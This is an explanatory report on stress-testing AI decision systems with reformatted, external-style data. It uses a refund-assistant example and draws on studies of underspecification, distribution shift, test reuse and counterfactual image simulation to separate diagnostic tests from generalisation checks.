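# Stress-testing AI decisions with reformatted data to find weaknesses and check generalisation

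## What an external-style stress test is

In a stress test, testers design inputs to find out whether an AI system fails to meet a stated expectation about its behaviour. An external-style stress test uses cases that look as though they came from outside the system's development: from another form, another kind of writer or another organisation's software. Testers usually take cases whose correct answers they already know and rewrite them in the new style. The method suits systems that choose among a few options, such as whether to approve a loan or whether to refuse a dangerous request, because testers can easily spot a switch from one option to another.

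### A refund assistant, on forms and in emails

Suppose an online retailer builds an assistant on a language model (a program trained on a large body of text to produce text in reply). The assistant reads refund requests and approves each one, denies it or escalates it to a human clerk. Policy allows refunds on unused goods within 30 days of delivery, and anything above $500 goes to a clerk. Every request the developers worked with came from a web form with separate fields for item, price, delivery date, condition and reason. The retailer now wants the assistant to handle emailed requests too, so testers rewrite 200 old forms as email threads. In one thread, a customer complains about the courier, a clerk asks when the parcel arrived, and the date appears two messages later, above a long signature.

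The *decision* is the option the assistant chooses: approve, deny or escalate. A reply that explains the policy courteously and accurately but ends in "deny" is still a denial. The *gold label* is the decision that the testers have judged correct for a case. The *input format* is how a case is presented to the system, including its layout, wording, register, order and surrounding instructions. The *answer format* is the form the reply must take, such as one letter, a field in JSON (a standard notation for structured data) or free text. A tester who replaces forms with emails and also replaces one-word replies with paragraphs has changed both formats at once, and cannot tell from the totals which change affected the results.

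Suppose a request concerns unopened headphones that cost $80 and arrived 12 days ago. The correct decision is to approve it whether it is written as a form or as a thread, so rewriting one as the other is a *decision-preserving change*. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much language models' scores change with the surface form of a question, uses nearly the same criterion, requiring that the expected gold answer stay the same and that no information needed to reach it be lost. If the testers instead move the delivery back to 45 days ago, the correct decision becomes a denial, so that edit is a *decision-changing control*. Without such controls, an assistant that approved everything would look perfectly stable. The *flip rate* is the share of cases whose decision differs between two versions of the same case. If 14 of the 200 requests get one decision as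 a form and another as a thread, the flip rate is 7%.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applies both kinds of edit to school-level mathematics problems. Six families of edits, including formatting, leave the answer unchanged. A seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the correct response is to refuse.

New requests from the web form are *in-distribution* because they come from the same source and process as the data the developers used to build the assistant. Email threads are *out-of-distribution*. Out-of-distribution cases are *external data* if someone collected them independently of the system's development, from a setting the retailer wants to make a claim about. Threads that customers sent to the inbox would qualify. The testers' rewritten forms are only *external-style data*, because they resemble data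 from an outside source but were not collected from it.

Medical statisticians have long made a related distinction between internal and external validation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes internal validation as a check on the patient population the model was developed from, and external validation as a check on new patients, usually from another time or place. *Targeted validation* adds that the new patients should come from the population in which doctors intend to use the model. A rewritten web form doesn't meet that standard, because the customers, purchases and disputes are still the same. People who write emails may ask for things that form users never do, such as two refunds in one message.

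### A term without a settled definition

"External-style stress test" has no settled definition in the literature, and "stress test" alone refers to quite different exercises. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) uses the term for rewording, which lowered two small language models' accuracy on science questions by 6 to 10 points. *ClinicalBench* (2026), which tests question answering over hospital records, describes itself as an in-distribution stress test and says it does not measure external generalisation. In *Signed Evidence Flow* (2026), an "external finance stress test" is a trial on three real public data sets that were not used to develop the method. In *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress* (2026), the "stress" captions are the ones whose meaning changes, which is nearly the opposite of the paraphrase study's usage.

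Related terms are no better defined. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls the word "validation" ill defined and inconsistently used. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute about a draft guide, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation in general as "only beginning to emerge".

In this report, an external-style stress test is one whose cases imitate an outside source but are not sampled from the setting where the AI will be used. This affects what a score can show. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) warns that when test data differ in known ways from the target population, a poor result may reflect the data and a good one may be due to chance.

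### Why a held-out test can miss brittle decisions

Developers usually check a decision system with a held-out test. They set aside a random part of their data, build the system on the rest and measure its performance on the part they set aside. Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) note that a clinical AI system may perform differently on new data than it did in testing, particularly when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data.

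For example, one version of the refund assistant might find the delivery date by its meaning, while another might take whatever date follows the price. The refund form always prints the delivery date there, so the two versions make identical decisions on every held-out form, however many are tested. In an email thread, the first date after the price may be the date of the complaint, which the second version would mistake for the delivery date.

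*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the standard treatment of this problem. In its notation, a predictor *f* maps an input *x* to a label *y*, and the training data come from a distribution P. The risk of *f* is its expected loss E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)], the average penalty for its errors on cases from P. A training pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model, is underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same risk. Held-out data also come from P, so these predictors score about the same on a held-out test, even if they behave very differently on data from other distributions.

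Their simplest illustration is an epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 5. Both pairs therefore fit early case counts equally well, but they imply different epidemics later. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, two parameter sets that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

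Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which a model does well on the training data by relying on a bad cue. In one collection of images, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a classifier that relied on the ink scored well. One would expect every well-trained model to share that defect. If the problem is underspecification, models from the same pipeline should instead disagree with one another once the data change.

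Retraining experiments support this. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random elements of training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a wider spread among 100 copies of the language model BERT, which they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

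Recent systems show the same pattern. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser six times with different seeds. The six runs' error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The run that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on the different collection.

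An experiment on hospital records is closest to the refund case because it counted decisions. D'Amour and colleagues retrained a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly related to the diagnosis. Two models that differed only in random seed each changed many decisions after these edits, mostly for different patients and moments. The researchers concede that the edits were not perfectly decision-preserving, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests carry some information about the patient.

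A retailer that rents a commercial language model cannot retrain it 50 times. It has one of the many models that the developer's pipeline might have produced, and it cannot tell from its own forms which kind it got. Changing the inputs to a fixed model gives more direct evidence for that situation. Romanou and colleagues did this with six multiple-choice benchmarks. Under the most damaging word-level edit, such as typos or split words, accuracy fell on average by 9.32% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and by 6.49% for Claude Opus 4.5. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 5.66% for GPT-5 and by only 0.38% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and each question ran once per wording, so some of the instability in individual answers may be ordinary randomness. The results also come from exam questions, which are quite different from refund decisions.

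Models do not always do much worse on data from a new source, either. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, reviewed common pairings of a training set with an out-of-distribution test set. In 14 of them, at least one model scored above 90% on familiar data and lost no more than 3 points on the new data. They therefore distinguish between tests that only use data from another source and tests with inputs designed to be hard. External-style cases fit neither category exactly, because testers design them to resemble another source but not necessarily to be difficult. The retailer has to find out whether email threads are difficult for the refund assistant.

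### Three ways to test an expectation

D'Amour and colleagues treat a stress test as an attempt to falsify a "contract", an explicit statement of how a predictor should behave. A held-out test checks one narrow contract, about average performance on future data from P. The retailer cares about a different contract, that the decision should depend on the facts that the refund policy mentions and not on whether they arrive in a form or a thread. One clear flip on a properly rewritten request violates that contract, whereas two hundred requests without a flip show only that it held for those requests and that style of email. Passing one stress test is also weak evidence about the next, because D'Amour and colleagues found that scores on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated across their retrained language models.

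They sort stress tests into three families. A *stratified evaluation* compares subgroups within a standard test set D′. The tester picks a feature A, collects the cases where A has the value *a* into a stratum D′ₐ, and computes the same score for each stratum. The retailer could compare clothing with electronics, or short reasons with long ones. The cases aren't rewritten, so a stratified evaluation of the forms doesn't test performance on emails. It can still expose differences that an overall score hides. For example, ten skin-condition classifiers from one pipeline varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall, although sampling noise looked like an unlikely explanation for only one of the four types examined.

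In a *shifted evaluation*, the tester measures average performance on a new distribution P′ that differs from P in a specific way. One way to produce P′ is to apply a transformation T to familiar cases and keep their labels, so that each pair (*x*, *y*) becomes (T(*x*), *y*). Examples include pixelating photographs and turning refund forms into threads. The other is to collect new cases by a different procedure, such as sampling real threads from the inbox.

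A *contrastive evaluation* works on single cases. From a base input *x*ᵢ, the tester makes a matched set *z*ᵢ of versions Tⱼ(*x*ᵢ), each produced by a different transformation, and then scores the relations between the decisions on them. If every transformation preserves the correct decision, any disagreement within the set is a fault. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) interprets such pairs causally. X(z) and X(z′) are two versions of one input that differ only through an intervention on an attribute z, which in the refund example is the format. The paper also cautions that fundamental questions about the use and meaning of these tests remain open.

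Contrastive tests can also require the decision to change. Gupta and colleagues describe invariance tests, in which the prediction should stay the same, and directional tests, in which it should change. They also used contrast sets, which are groups of minimally different examples, and gave a model credit only if it got every example in a group right. The language model Flan-T5-11B scored much lower on that measure than on the original examples alone.

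A reformatted test is a shifted evaluation if the tester averages the assistant's accuracy over the 200 threads, and a contrastive one if the tester compares each thread with its own form. The choice affects what the tester can detect. If the assistant gets 190 requests right in each format, its average accuracy is the same, but seven decisions may have gone from right to wrong and seven others from wrong to right, which is a flip rate of 7%. Real threads from the inbox have no matching form, so the tester can ordinarily measure only average accuracy on them.

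A *diagnostic test* is a stress test designed to locate a weakness and its cause. For example, it might check whether the assistant loses track of the delivery date when the date appears late in a thread. A *generalisation check* tests whether performance carries over to a specified range of new data, such as the emails customers will send the retailer next quarter.

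## How a diagnostic test differs from a generalisation check

Suppose the refund assistant decides 20 of 200 emails wrongly. The retailer's conclusion should depend on how the emails were chosen. If testers wrote them to bury the delivery date, the retailer has learned where to look for a fault, whereas a random sample from last month's inbox would show that the assistant gets roughly 10% of emails wrong.

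| | Diagnostic test | Generalisation check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | A named feature of the input, such as a late delivery date, does not change decisions that it should leave alone | Decisions on a stated range of new cases, such as next quarter's emails, are about as good as on familiar ones |
| How testers choose cases | To provoke a suspected failure | By random sampling from the stated range |
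| What varies | One feature at a time, or a few in planned combinations | Everything that differs between the old source and the new one |
| Main measure | Flip rate between matched versions | Error rate, with a margin for sampling error |
| Reuse after a repair | Yes, to see whether the repair worked on these cases | No, the next check needs fresh cases |
| What a pass permits one to say | The suspected weakness did not appear in these cases | The error rate in this range is probably below a stated figure |
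| What a fail permits one to say | The assistant has this weakness | Performance does not carry over, for reasons still unknown |

Most of these differences follow from how much varies at once. If testers change only where the delivery date appears and the decision flips, the date's position probably caused the change. Real emails differ from forms in length, tone, products, customers and kinds of dispute, so any of these could explain a higher error rate on emails. Testers get a clear answer from the diagnostic test because they keep nearly everything else constant, but the test can't reveal problems with anything they kept constant.

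A pass also supports different conclusions in the two kinds of test. If the assistant makes no errors on 200 emails drawn at random, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate in that inbox is below about 1.5%. The retailer can't calculate such a limit from 200 emails that testers wrote themselves, because those emails aren't a sample from any inbox.

A generalisation check gives evidence of *external validity*. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) uses that term for whether the evidence extends to the people, circumstances, time periods and workflows in which an institution will use a system. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the evidence must be stronger the further the claim is from what the test measured. A high score on olympiad mathematics gives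 fair support to a claim about textbook linear algebra and much less to a claim about human-level reasoning. For the retailer, April emails are close to a random sample of March emails and considerably further from rewritten web forms. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* calls external validity understudied, although new methods often do worse than expected on data sets similar to those their developers reported results on.

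### Why hard cases give no failure rate

Let *w* be the share of real emails in which the delivery date comes late, *h* the assistant's error rate on those emails, and *e* its error rate on all the others. The failure rate in use is then

R = *w*·*h* + (1 − *w*)·*e*.

A diagnostic test built from late-date emails can at best estimate *h*. Suppose *h* is 30% and *e* is 1%. The assistant then fails on about 1.6% of the inbox if 2% of customers write such emails, and on 12.6% if 40% do. The testers would see the same 30% in both cases.

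Even the estimate of *h* goes wrong if testers keep only the emails that fooled the assistant. ImageNet-A was built in this way. It is an offshoot of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to test image classifiers. Its makers downloaded labelled photographs from several websites and kept the ones that a widely used classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong, so ResNet-50's error rate on the set is 100%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared other models on ImageNet-A. Models that were less accurate than ResNet-50 on the standard ImageNet test scored close to chance. Among the more accurate models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the standard test came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A.

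They describe a similar case in language processing. When researchers published Swag, a filtered test of common-sense inference, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. Such filtering can produce cases that are hard mainly for the models that existed at the time, so a low score on them may be poor evidence about the task or the next model.

The same caution applies to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Mukundan and colleagues discuss a physician-led exercise that tested four public chatbots on 222 medical questions. Between 5% and 13% of each chatbot's answers were rated unsafe. This shows that the chatbots can give harmful advice but, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, it doesn't estimate how often they do so in routine use.

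### What a repair does to a test set

Suppose the testers find that late dates cause most of the errors in their 200 threads. The developers try twenty new sets of instructions and keep the one that removes the most errors. It is sensible to rerun the same threads to confirm that those errors are gone. But the developers chose these instructions because they did well on these threads, and some of that success may be luck or a fit to these customers. The new score will probably overstate how well the assistant handles other threads, even though nobody trained it on these ones.

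The analysis in Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separates this effect from others. Let L_S be a model's error rate on an old test set S, and L_D its error rate over the whole source D from which S came. L_S′ and L_D′ are the same quantities for a new test set and its source. Then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

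The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, which grows when developers tune a system against S. The middle bracket is the *distribution gap*, the real difference between the two sources. The last is random sampling error in the new set. A set that nobody has used for repairs or choices has no adaptivity gap, which is why an untouched check is worth protecting.

It is especially easy to read too much into small test sets in this way. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, examined E-DAIC, a widely used set of English interviews whose official test set has only 56 participants. They built 96 versions of a depression detector and ranked them both on the official test and by cross-validation on the other 219 participants, repeatedly training on most of that group and testing on the rest. The winner on the official test came 41st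 by cross-validation, and the cross-validation winner came 20th on the official test. When they redrew the 56 participants at random 4,000 times, the official winner stayed first in only 32.3% of draws. They attribute part of the disagreement to differences between the official test participants and the rest, but a team that chose its detector by the official test would still have been choosing partly on noise.

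One remedy is to divide the data before looking at it. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study language models that pick from a fixed list of options and abstain when likely to be wrong. They design the abstention rule on one half of their calibration cases and test it on the other.

The best-known evidence on reuse is more reassuring. By 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same ImageNet images for almost ten years, and many suspected that the scores had lost their meaning. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test with 10,000 new photographs. They used the same photo-sharing site, chose pictures uploaded at about the same time, and gave online workers the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, from 82.9% to 72.2% for the model that had led on the old images. The ranking of models, however, barely changed. Across all of them,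 new accuracy followed the line

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2%.

The slope is above 1, meaning that each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new test. If tuning had only fitted models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to the distribution gap, though they concede that they cannot exclude an adaptivity gap of the same size for every model.

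Their follow-up shows how easily the distribution gap arises. They made three versions of the new test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how often workers had matched a photograph to its label. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the version closest to it, but 2.1 points higher for the version with the most frequently matched photographs. The choice among valid photographs therefore moved the average score by about 14 points.

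A test's scores and the ranking they produce can therefore differ greatly in reliability. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo interprets the ImageNet result as showing that a benchmark can guide development like a compass without certifying that a system is ready. A retailer choosing between two versions of its assistant needs only the ranking, but to decide whether the assistant can approve refunds unsupervised, it needs the error rate itself. Koyejo also warns that the ranking can become unreliable, for example when some developers train towards the test more than others. A small test can also make the ranking unreliable, as with E-DAIC, where 56 interviews are far too few to separate 96 similar systems.

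### Can a simulated shift stand in for a real one?

Rewriting forms is cheaper than collecting emails, so it would be convenient if a diagnostic test also predicted performance on outside data. Taori and colleagues looked for such a link across 204 image classifiers. They first had to deal with a complication, which is that models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to score higher everywhere. They therefore measured *effective robustness*,

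ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)),

where acc₁ is model *f*'s accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect of an ordinary model with that standard accuracy. A model with positive ρ holds up better than its standard score would predict.

They then compared ρ on simulated shifts with ρ on Recht and colleagues' new photographs, using models that weren't trained in the standard way. For image corruptions such as noise, blur and artificial fog, the correlation was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes calculated to make a model misclassify an image, it was −0.05. A model's resistance to simulated damage therefore barely predicted how well it would perform on new photographs. Taori and colleagues cite a similar finding by Belinkov and Bisk for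 text, where robustness to artificial one-word substitutions carried over only partly to natural ones.

These correlations are for averages over many kinds of corruption, and individual kinds can correlate more strongly. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that robustness to artificial blur predicts robustness to real blur well, while other experiments found no correlation between robustness to the usual artificial corruptions and robustness to natural ones. This suggests that testers should simulate the specific change they expect.

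Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, tested that idea on medical images. In the mammography experiment, they trained nine classifiers to sort breast density into four categories, using three model designs with three random seeds each. All the training images came from one model of scanner, and they wanted to know how the classifiers would do on images from three other scanners.

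They simulated the change with a separate generative model trained on images from all the scanners. It encodes a mammogram as a set of hidden variables, replaces the recorded scanner type and rebuilds the image from the same variables. The result is a *counterfactual* image, an estimate of how the same breast would have looked on another machine. For comparison, they assembled sets of real images from each of the other scanners, with the same number of images and mix of density categories as the simulated sets, so that a difference in density mix could not explain a change in score.

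Each classifier then had two results per scanner, the change in its AUC on simulated images and the change on real ones. AUC measures how reliably a classifier ranks images that belong to a category above images that don't. Nine classifiers and three scanners gave 27 pairs of changes. Stammel and colleagues compared the simulated and real changes by direction (whether AUC rose in both cases or fell in both), by correlation, and by mean absolute error, the average distance between the simulated change and the real one.

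Simulated and real changes had the same direction in 26 of the 27 combinations (96%) and correlated at r = 0.69. The simulation underestimated the real losses, most of all for the Senograph 2000D scanner. Classical perturbations, which adjusted brightness, contrast, sharpness, gamma or blur by a fixed amount, suggested almost no loss and correlated less well with the real changes.

The method was less successful at predicting the size of the change in performance. For the Clearview scanner, the simulation was off by 0.003 AUC on average and the best classical perturbation by 0.013. For the Senograph, the errors were nearly the same, at 0.031 and 0.033, and for the Lorad, the simulation was slightly worse, at 0.007 against 0.004. The new scanners generally lowered performance, so a test that always predicted a fall would also have done well on direction, where the method scored 96%.

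The team's chest X-ray experiment is a harder test of direction, because moving pneumonia detectors to one manufacturer's scanner lowered their performance while moving them to the other's raised it. The simulation got the direction right for all 18 classifiers, and its changes correlated with the real ones at 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best classical perturbation. It was much less accurate at ranking the classifiers, with a Kendall's τ of 0.49 (the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders). If all nine classifiers moved to one scanner got worse and all nine moved to the other got better, a simulation that predicted only those directions and ordered the classifiers at random within each group would have an expected τ of about 0.53. The experiment is therefore good evidence that simulation can distinguish harmful scanner changes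 from harmless ones, but weak evidence that it can identify the most robust classifier.

In both experiments, the generative model had been given images from the target scanners, though without diagnostic labels. The retailer could do the equivalent by reading several hundred real emails before rewriting its forms in the same style. This is reasonable, but it simulates a change the retailer already knows about. The experiments don't show that testers can simulate a source they have never seen.

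### When a high score stays at home

Ishikawa and Duke's audit shows how badly a system's score on data from its own collection can mislead. They reproduced two publicly available systems that decide from an interview whether a person is depressed. One was trained on CMDC, a collection of interviews in Chinese. It reached an F1 of about 0.95 on people from CMDC who were not in its training data. F1 combines the share of flagged people who are depressed with the share of depressed people who are flagged, with a maximum of 1.

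They then ran the system unchanged on two other Chinese collections. It scored 0.265 on MODMA, which has 36 people, and between 0.127 and 0.446 on PDCH, which has 62. These scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for depressed people and the F1 for everyone else, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 0.95, but the different formula can't explain such a large gap. The other system combines speech and text and was built on a collection called ANDROIDS, where it reached a macro-F1 of 0.955. It scored between 0.238 and 0.503 on four outside collections. Its text component relies on an Italian language model, so its failure on Chinese and English interviews is less surprising.

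Such results rule out the claim that these systems work in every setting, but they don't explain the failure, and the details suggest several causes. Scores on PDCH vary because depression was defined in three ways, each with a different cut-off on a clinical rating scale. The system made the same decisions each time, so its score more than tripled only because the gold labels changed.

The CMDC system's result on E-DAIC suggests another cause. It scored 0.238, the same score as a rule that called all 275 participants depressed, when 86 count as depressed. The system may therefore have been putting nearly everyone on the same side of its cut-off. A new cut-off might partly repair this, but it might not help much, because the system also ranked depressed participants above the others only slightly better than chance. Ishikawa and Duke say they do not offer a definitive account of why each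 transfer failed.

The same audit includes a diagnostic test, which examines what the detectors rely on rather than how well they generalise. For each E-DAIC participant, an automated annotator picked out passages with a lot of talk about symptoms and passages with little. Text-based detectors rated the same person's probability of depression 0.422 higher, on average, on the symptom-heavy passages. The ratings from audio-based detectors hardly changed (−0.004). Because both kinds of passage came from the same person, differences between people cannot explain the gap. The text detectors evidently depend heavily on explicit mention of symptoms, although the size of the effect depends on how the annotator chose the passages.

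That finding suggests a weakness to look for elsewhere, such as in interviews where nobody asks about sleep or mood. It does not give an error rate for another clinic. It also does not explain the CMDC system's failure, because Ishikawa and Duke ran this test on other detectors.

### Claims that stop where the test stops

Some researchers state these limits themselves. *ClinicalBench*, the hospital-records test, does not claim to measure external generalisation. Its 400 questions about the records of 43 patients test whether a system confuses what a note affirms with what it denies, or a patient's own illness with a relative's. The records are real, but they come from a single site, the patients are a convenience sample, and the questions were written from the same records that the system searches.

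Within that scope, the test can still support a useful comparison. On 50 questions that two outside physicians judged, a retrieval method that tracks denials and dates answered correctly 22 percentage points more often than the language model alone. This result does not show whether the gain would hold for another hospital's notes, which might use other templates and abbreviations.

Mathematical guarantees have the same kind of boundary. In SHIFT-JEV, a model answers a case *x* only if a risk score *r*(*x*) is at or below a threshold τ. The quantity to control is the error rate among the cases it answers,

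R(τ) = Pr[decision is wrong | *r*(*x*) ≤ τ].

Saeed and colleagues try thresholds from strict to permissive on the held-back half of the calibration data, calculating an upper confidence limit on R(τ) for each. They stop at the first threshold whose limit reaches the target, say 10%, and use the last one that passed. This keeps the true error rate at or below 10% with at least 90% probability if the calibration cases and the new cases are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same source, so shuffling them together would make no statistical difference.

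Emails and web forms are not exchangeable, and Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data do not represent. They can still count failures, so they ran models trained with three random seeds on nine shifted sets of cases that the guarantee did not cover, which gave 27 tests. The error rate exceeded the 10% target less often with a risk score that combined several signs of uncertainty (5 tests for a small model and 3 for a larger one) than with a score that used only the model's highest option probability (15 and 5).

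A method can pass a test by answering almost nothing. With the target at 5%, the full method from Saeed and colleagues never exceeded it in any of the 27 tests on either model. It did this by abstaining on every shifted case with the small model and nearly every one with the larger model, and the researchers call the result vacuous themselves. Answering more cases would have been risky, because the small model's accuracy before any fine-tuning was 18.4% when it sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories, compared with 73.3% on familiar tasks. A retailer that reports only the error rate among emails its assistant answered could hide the same problem.

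### Early warning when outside data are scarce

Simulated shifts can still be useful evidence about new settings. Stammel and colleagues note that a proper outside check needs a large, matched and labelled set of cases. For a rare disease, a new scanner or a single small clinic, such a set may not exist before the system goes into use. Their method needs images from the target scanner and a record of which scanner took them, which are easier to get than expert diagnoses. They claim only that the simulation gives an informative signal about specific shifts that appear in the generator's data, and explicitly do not claim that it predicts performance under unseen conditions.

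The retailer is in the same position before it opens its inbox, with no customer emails to sample. But it can rewrite forms as email threads and find out within a day whether late delivery dates confuse the assistant. If they do, that is worth knowing even if such emails turn out to be rare. A clean result deserves less trust, because testers can only simulate the differences they have thought of, and a simulation can understate the effect of those. The mammography simulation usually got the direction right but still understated the losses.

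The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. Koyejo observes that a misleading score during development usually wastes some of the developers' work, while a misleading score at the point of release harms users who had no say in the test. So it makes sense for the retailer to delay the launch if the assistant fails on rewritten threads, but not to launch just because it passes. The retailer could instead open the inbox with clerks making every decision, and record what the assistant would have decided. A random sample of those emails would then give the retailer its first real estimate of the assistant's error rate.

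## Building reformatted cases that keep the right decision fixed

When the refund assistant approves a request on a form and denies the email made from it, the retailer can blame the email format only if both versions call for the same decision. A careless rewrite can easily change the right decision, for example by turning "unopened" into "barely used" or an exact delivery date into "a while ago". Enough such errors would make a sound assistant look unreliable.

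### From an expectation to a frozen test set

Testers begin by writing down what they expect. The retailer might expect the assistant to make the same decision on a request about one item whether the customer fills in the form or sends an email. A single pair of cases can disprove this. The expectation excludes emails that ask for two refunds, because the form can't express such a request.

They then list the facts that determine the correct decision. Under the retailer's policy, these are whether the goods are unused, how many days have passed since delivery, and the price. The rewrite must preserve these facts but can change the customer's name and mood, which don't affect the decision.

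The testers then choose one change and write the new version, preferably from the list of facts, because a direct rewrite tends to keep the old form's phrasing. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, when testing whether a business assistant picks the right action under a written policy. To make English versions of Korean cases, they had a language model write each one from its facts, because translations would have carried over Korean surface cues.

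Here is the headphones request in three versions:

| Version | Text | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Submitted: 14 May. Item: wireless headphones. Price: $80. Delivered: 2 May. Condition: unopened. Reason: wrong model. | Approve |
| Email with the same facts | Sent 14 May. "Hello, I bought some wireless headphones from you for $80. They came on 2 May and I haven't opened the box, but they're the wrong model. Could I have a refund, please? Thanks, Dana" | Approve |
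| Decision-changing control | The same email, except that the headphones "came on 30 March" | Deny |

The email keeps the facts in the form's order to avoid adding another difference. The control is the same email with one date changed, so that delivery falls 45 days before the request. If the assistant approves both emails, it may be ignoring the delivery date. A form with the 30 March date would complete the set and show whether the assistant uses the date in either format.

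The next step is to check that the rewrite has neither lost nor added a fact. Someone who hasn't seen the form reads the email and writes down the three facts. If these don't match the original list, the rewrite needs repair. Added facts are harder to catch. If Dana had mentioned that the courier crushed the box, for example, a rule about damaged goods might apply. A second reader should therefore look for any reasonable interpretation that would justify a different decision. For medical cases, such as the triage cases discussed later, that reader needs to be a clinician.

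Testers should also confirm the gold label on the new text instead of copying it from the old one. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) measured how often edits go wrong in *FLUKE*, their framework for making small linguistic edits to existing test cases. They had the language model GPT-4o make 17 kinds of edit and discarded individual edits that changed more of the text than expected. For the classification tasks, they paid annotators to judge whether each edit followed its instructions and read fluently. The annotators accepted 93% of rewrites into casual English but only 50% of edits that replaced a simple word with one built from a prefix or suffix.

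In a second round, annotators labelled the edited cases without knowing the original labels. For sentences from film reviews, which they labelled positive or negative, adding a negation changed the correct label 53% of the time. In 82% of cases, swapping two people in a sentence changed who a pronoun referred to. Testers therefore can't assume that a given kind of edit always preserves or always changes the correct decision.

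Finally, the testers freeze every case and label before running the assistant on any of the cases. Otherwise, they may be tempted to dismiss a failure by deciding that the case was ambiguous. Han and colleagues sealed their 300 cases with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes.

### Computing the label before writing the case

Human labelling is slow, and labelling by language models can fail badly. Han and colleagues first asked two commercial models to label cases independently. Agreement was poor on both sets of cases, with a κ of 0.47 and 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In 348 cases meant to test the choice between answering directly and looking something up with a software tool, the labelling models chose the tool only 3 times. The researchers concluded that the text of the cases did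 not convey the distinction they had in mind.

They then built a new benchmark in the reverse order, choosing the correct action before writing the text. Each case starts as a set of facts, such as whether the request needs live information, whether a required detail is missing and whether a human must review it. A program checks its rules against these facts in a fixed order, selects exactly one of seven actions as the label and records which rule applied. The actions include answering, asking for a missing detail, using a tool, escalating and refusing. Language models then write the policy and the customer's request without seeing the label.

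The retailer could do the same with a short program. If the price is above $500, the program escalates the case to a clerk. Otherwise, it approves the case if the goods are unused and arrived within the last 30 days, and denies it if not. The order of the rules matters. A $600 camera that arrived 45 days ago goes to a clerk under this program, but would be denied if the date rule came first. To write the program, the retailer has to choose the order before testing.

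A program that proves which action follows from the facts can't also prove that the written case expresses those facts. Han and colleagues therefore gave each finished case to two other language models, which had to independently recover the decision factors from the text alone. The researchers rejected the case if any factor didn't match. Another model searched for a reading that would make a different action correct. All these checking models came from outside the model family under test, and from different companies than the models that wrote the cases.

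The benchmark includes 30 pairs that work like the refund email and its control. In one pair from its public version, a customer asks about the progress of an insurance claim, and the two cases differ only in the line of the case notes about the claim's status. If that line leaves the status unspecified, the assistant should look it up, but if it gives the status, the assistant should simply answer.

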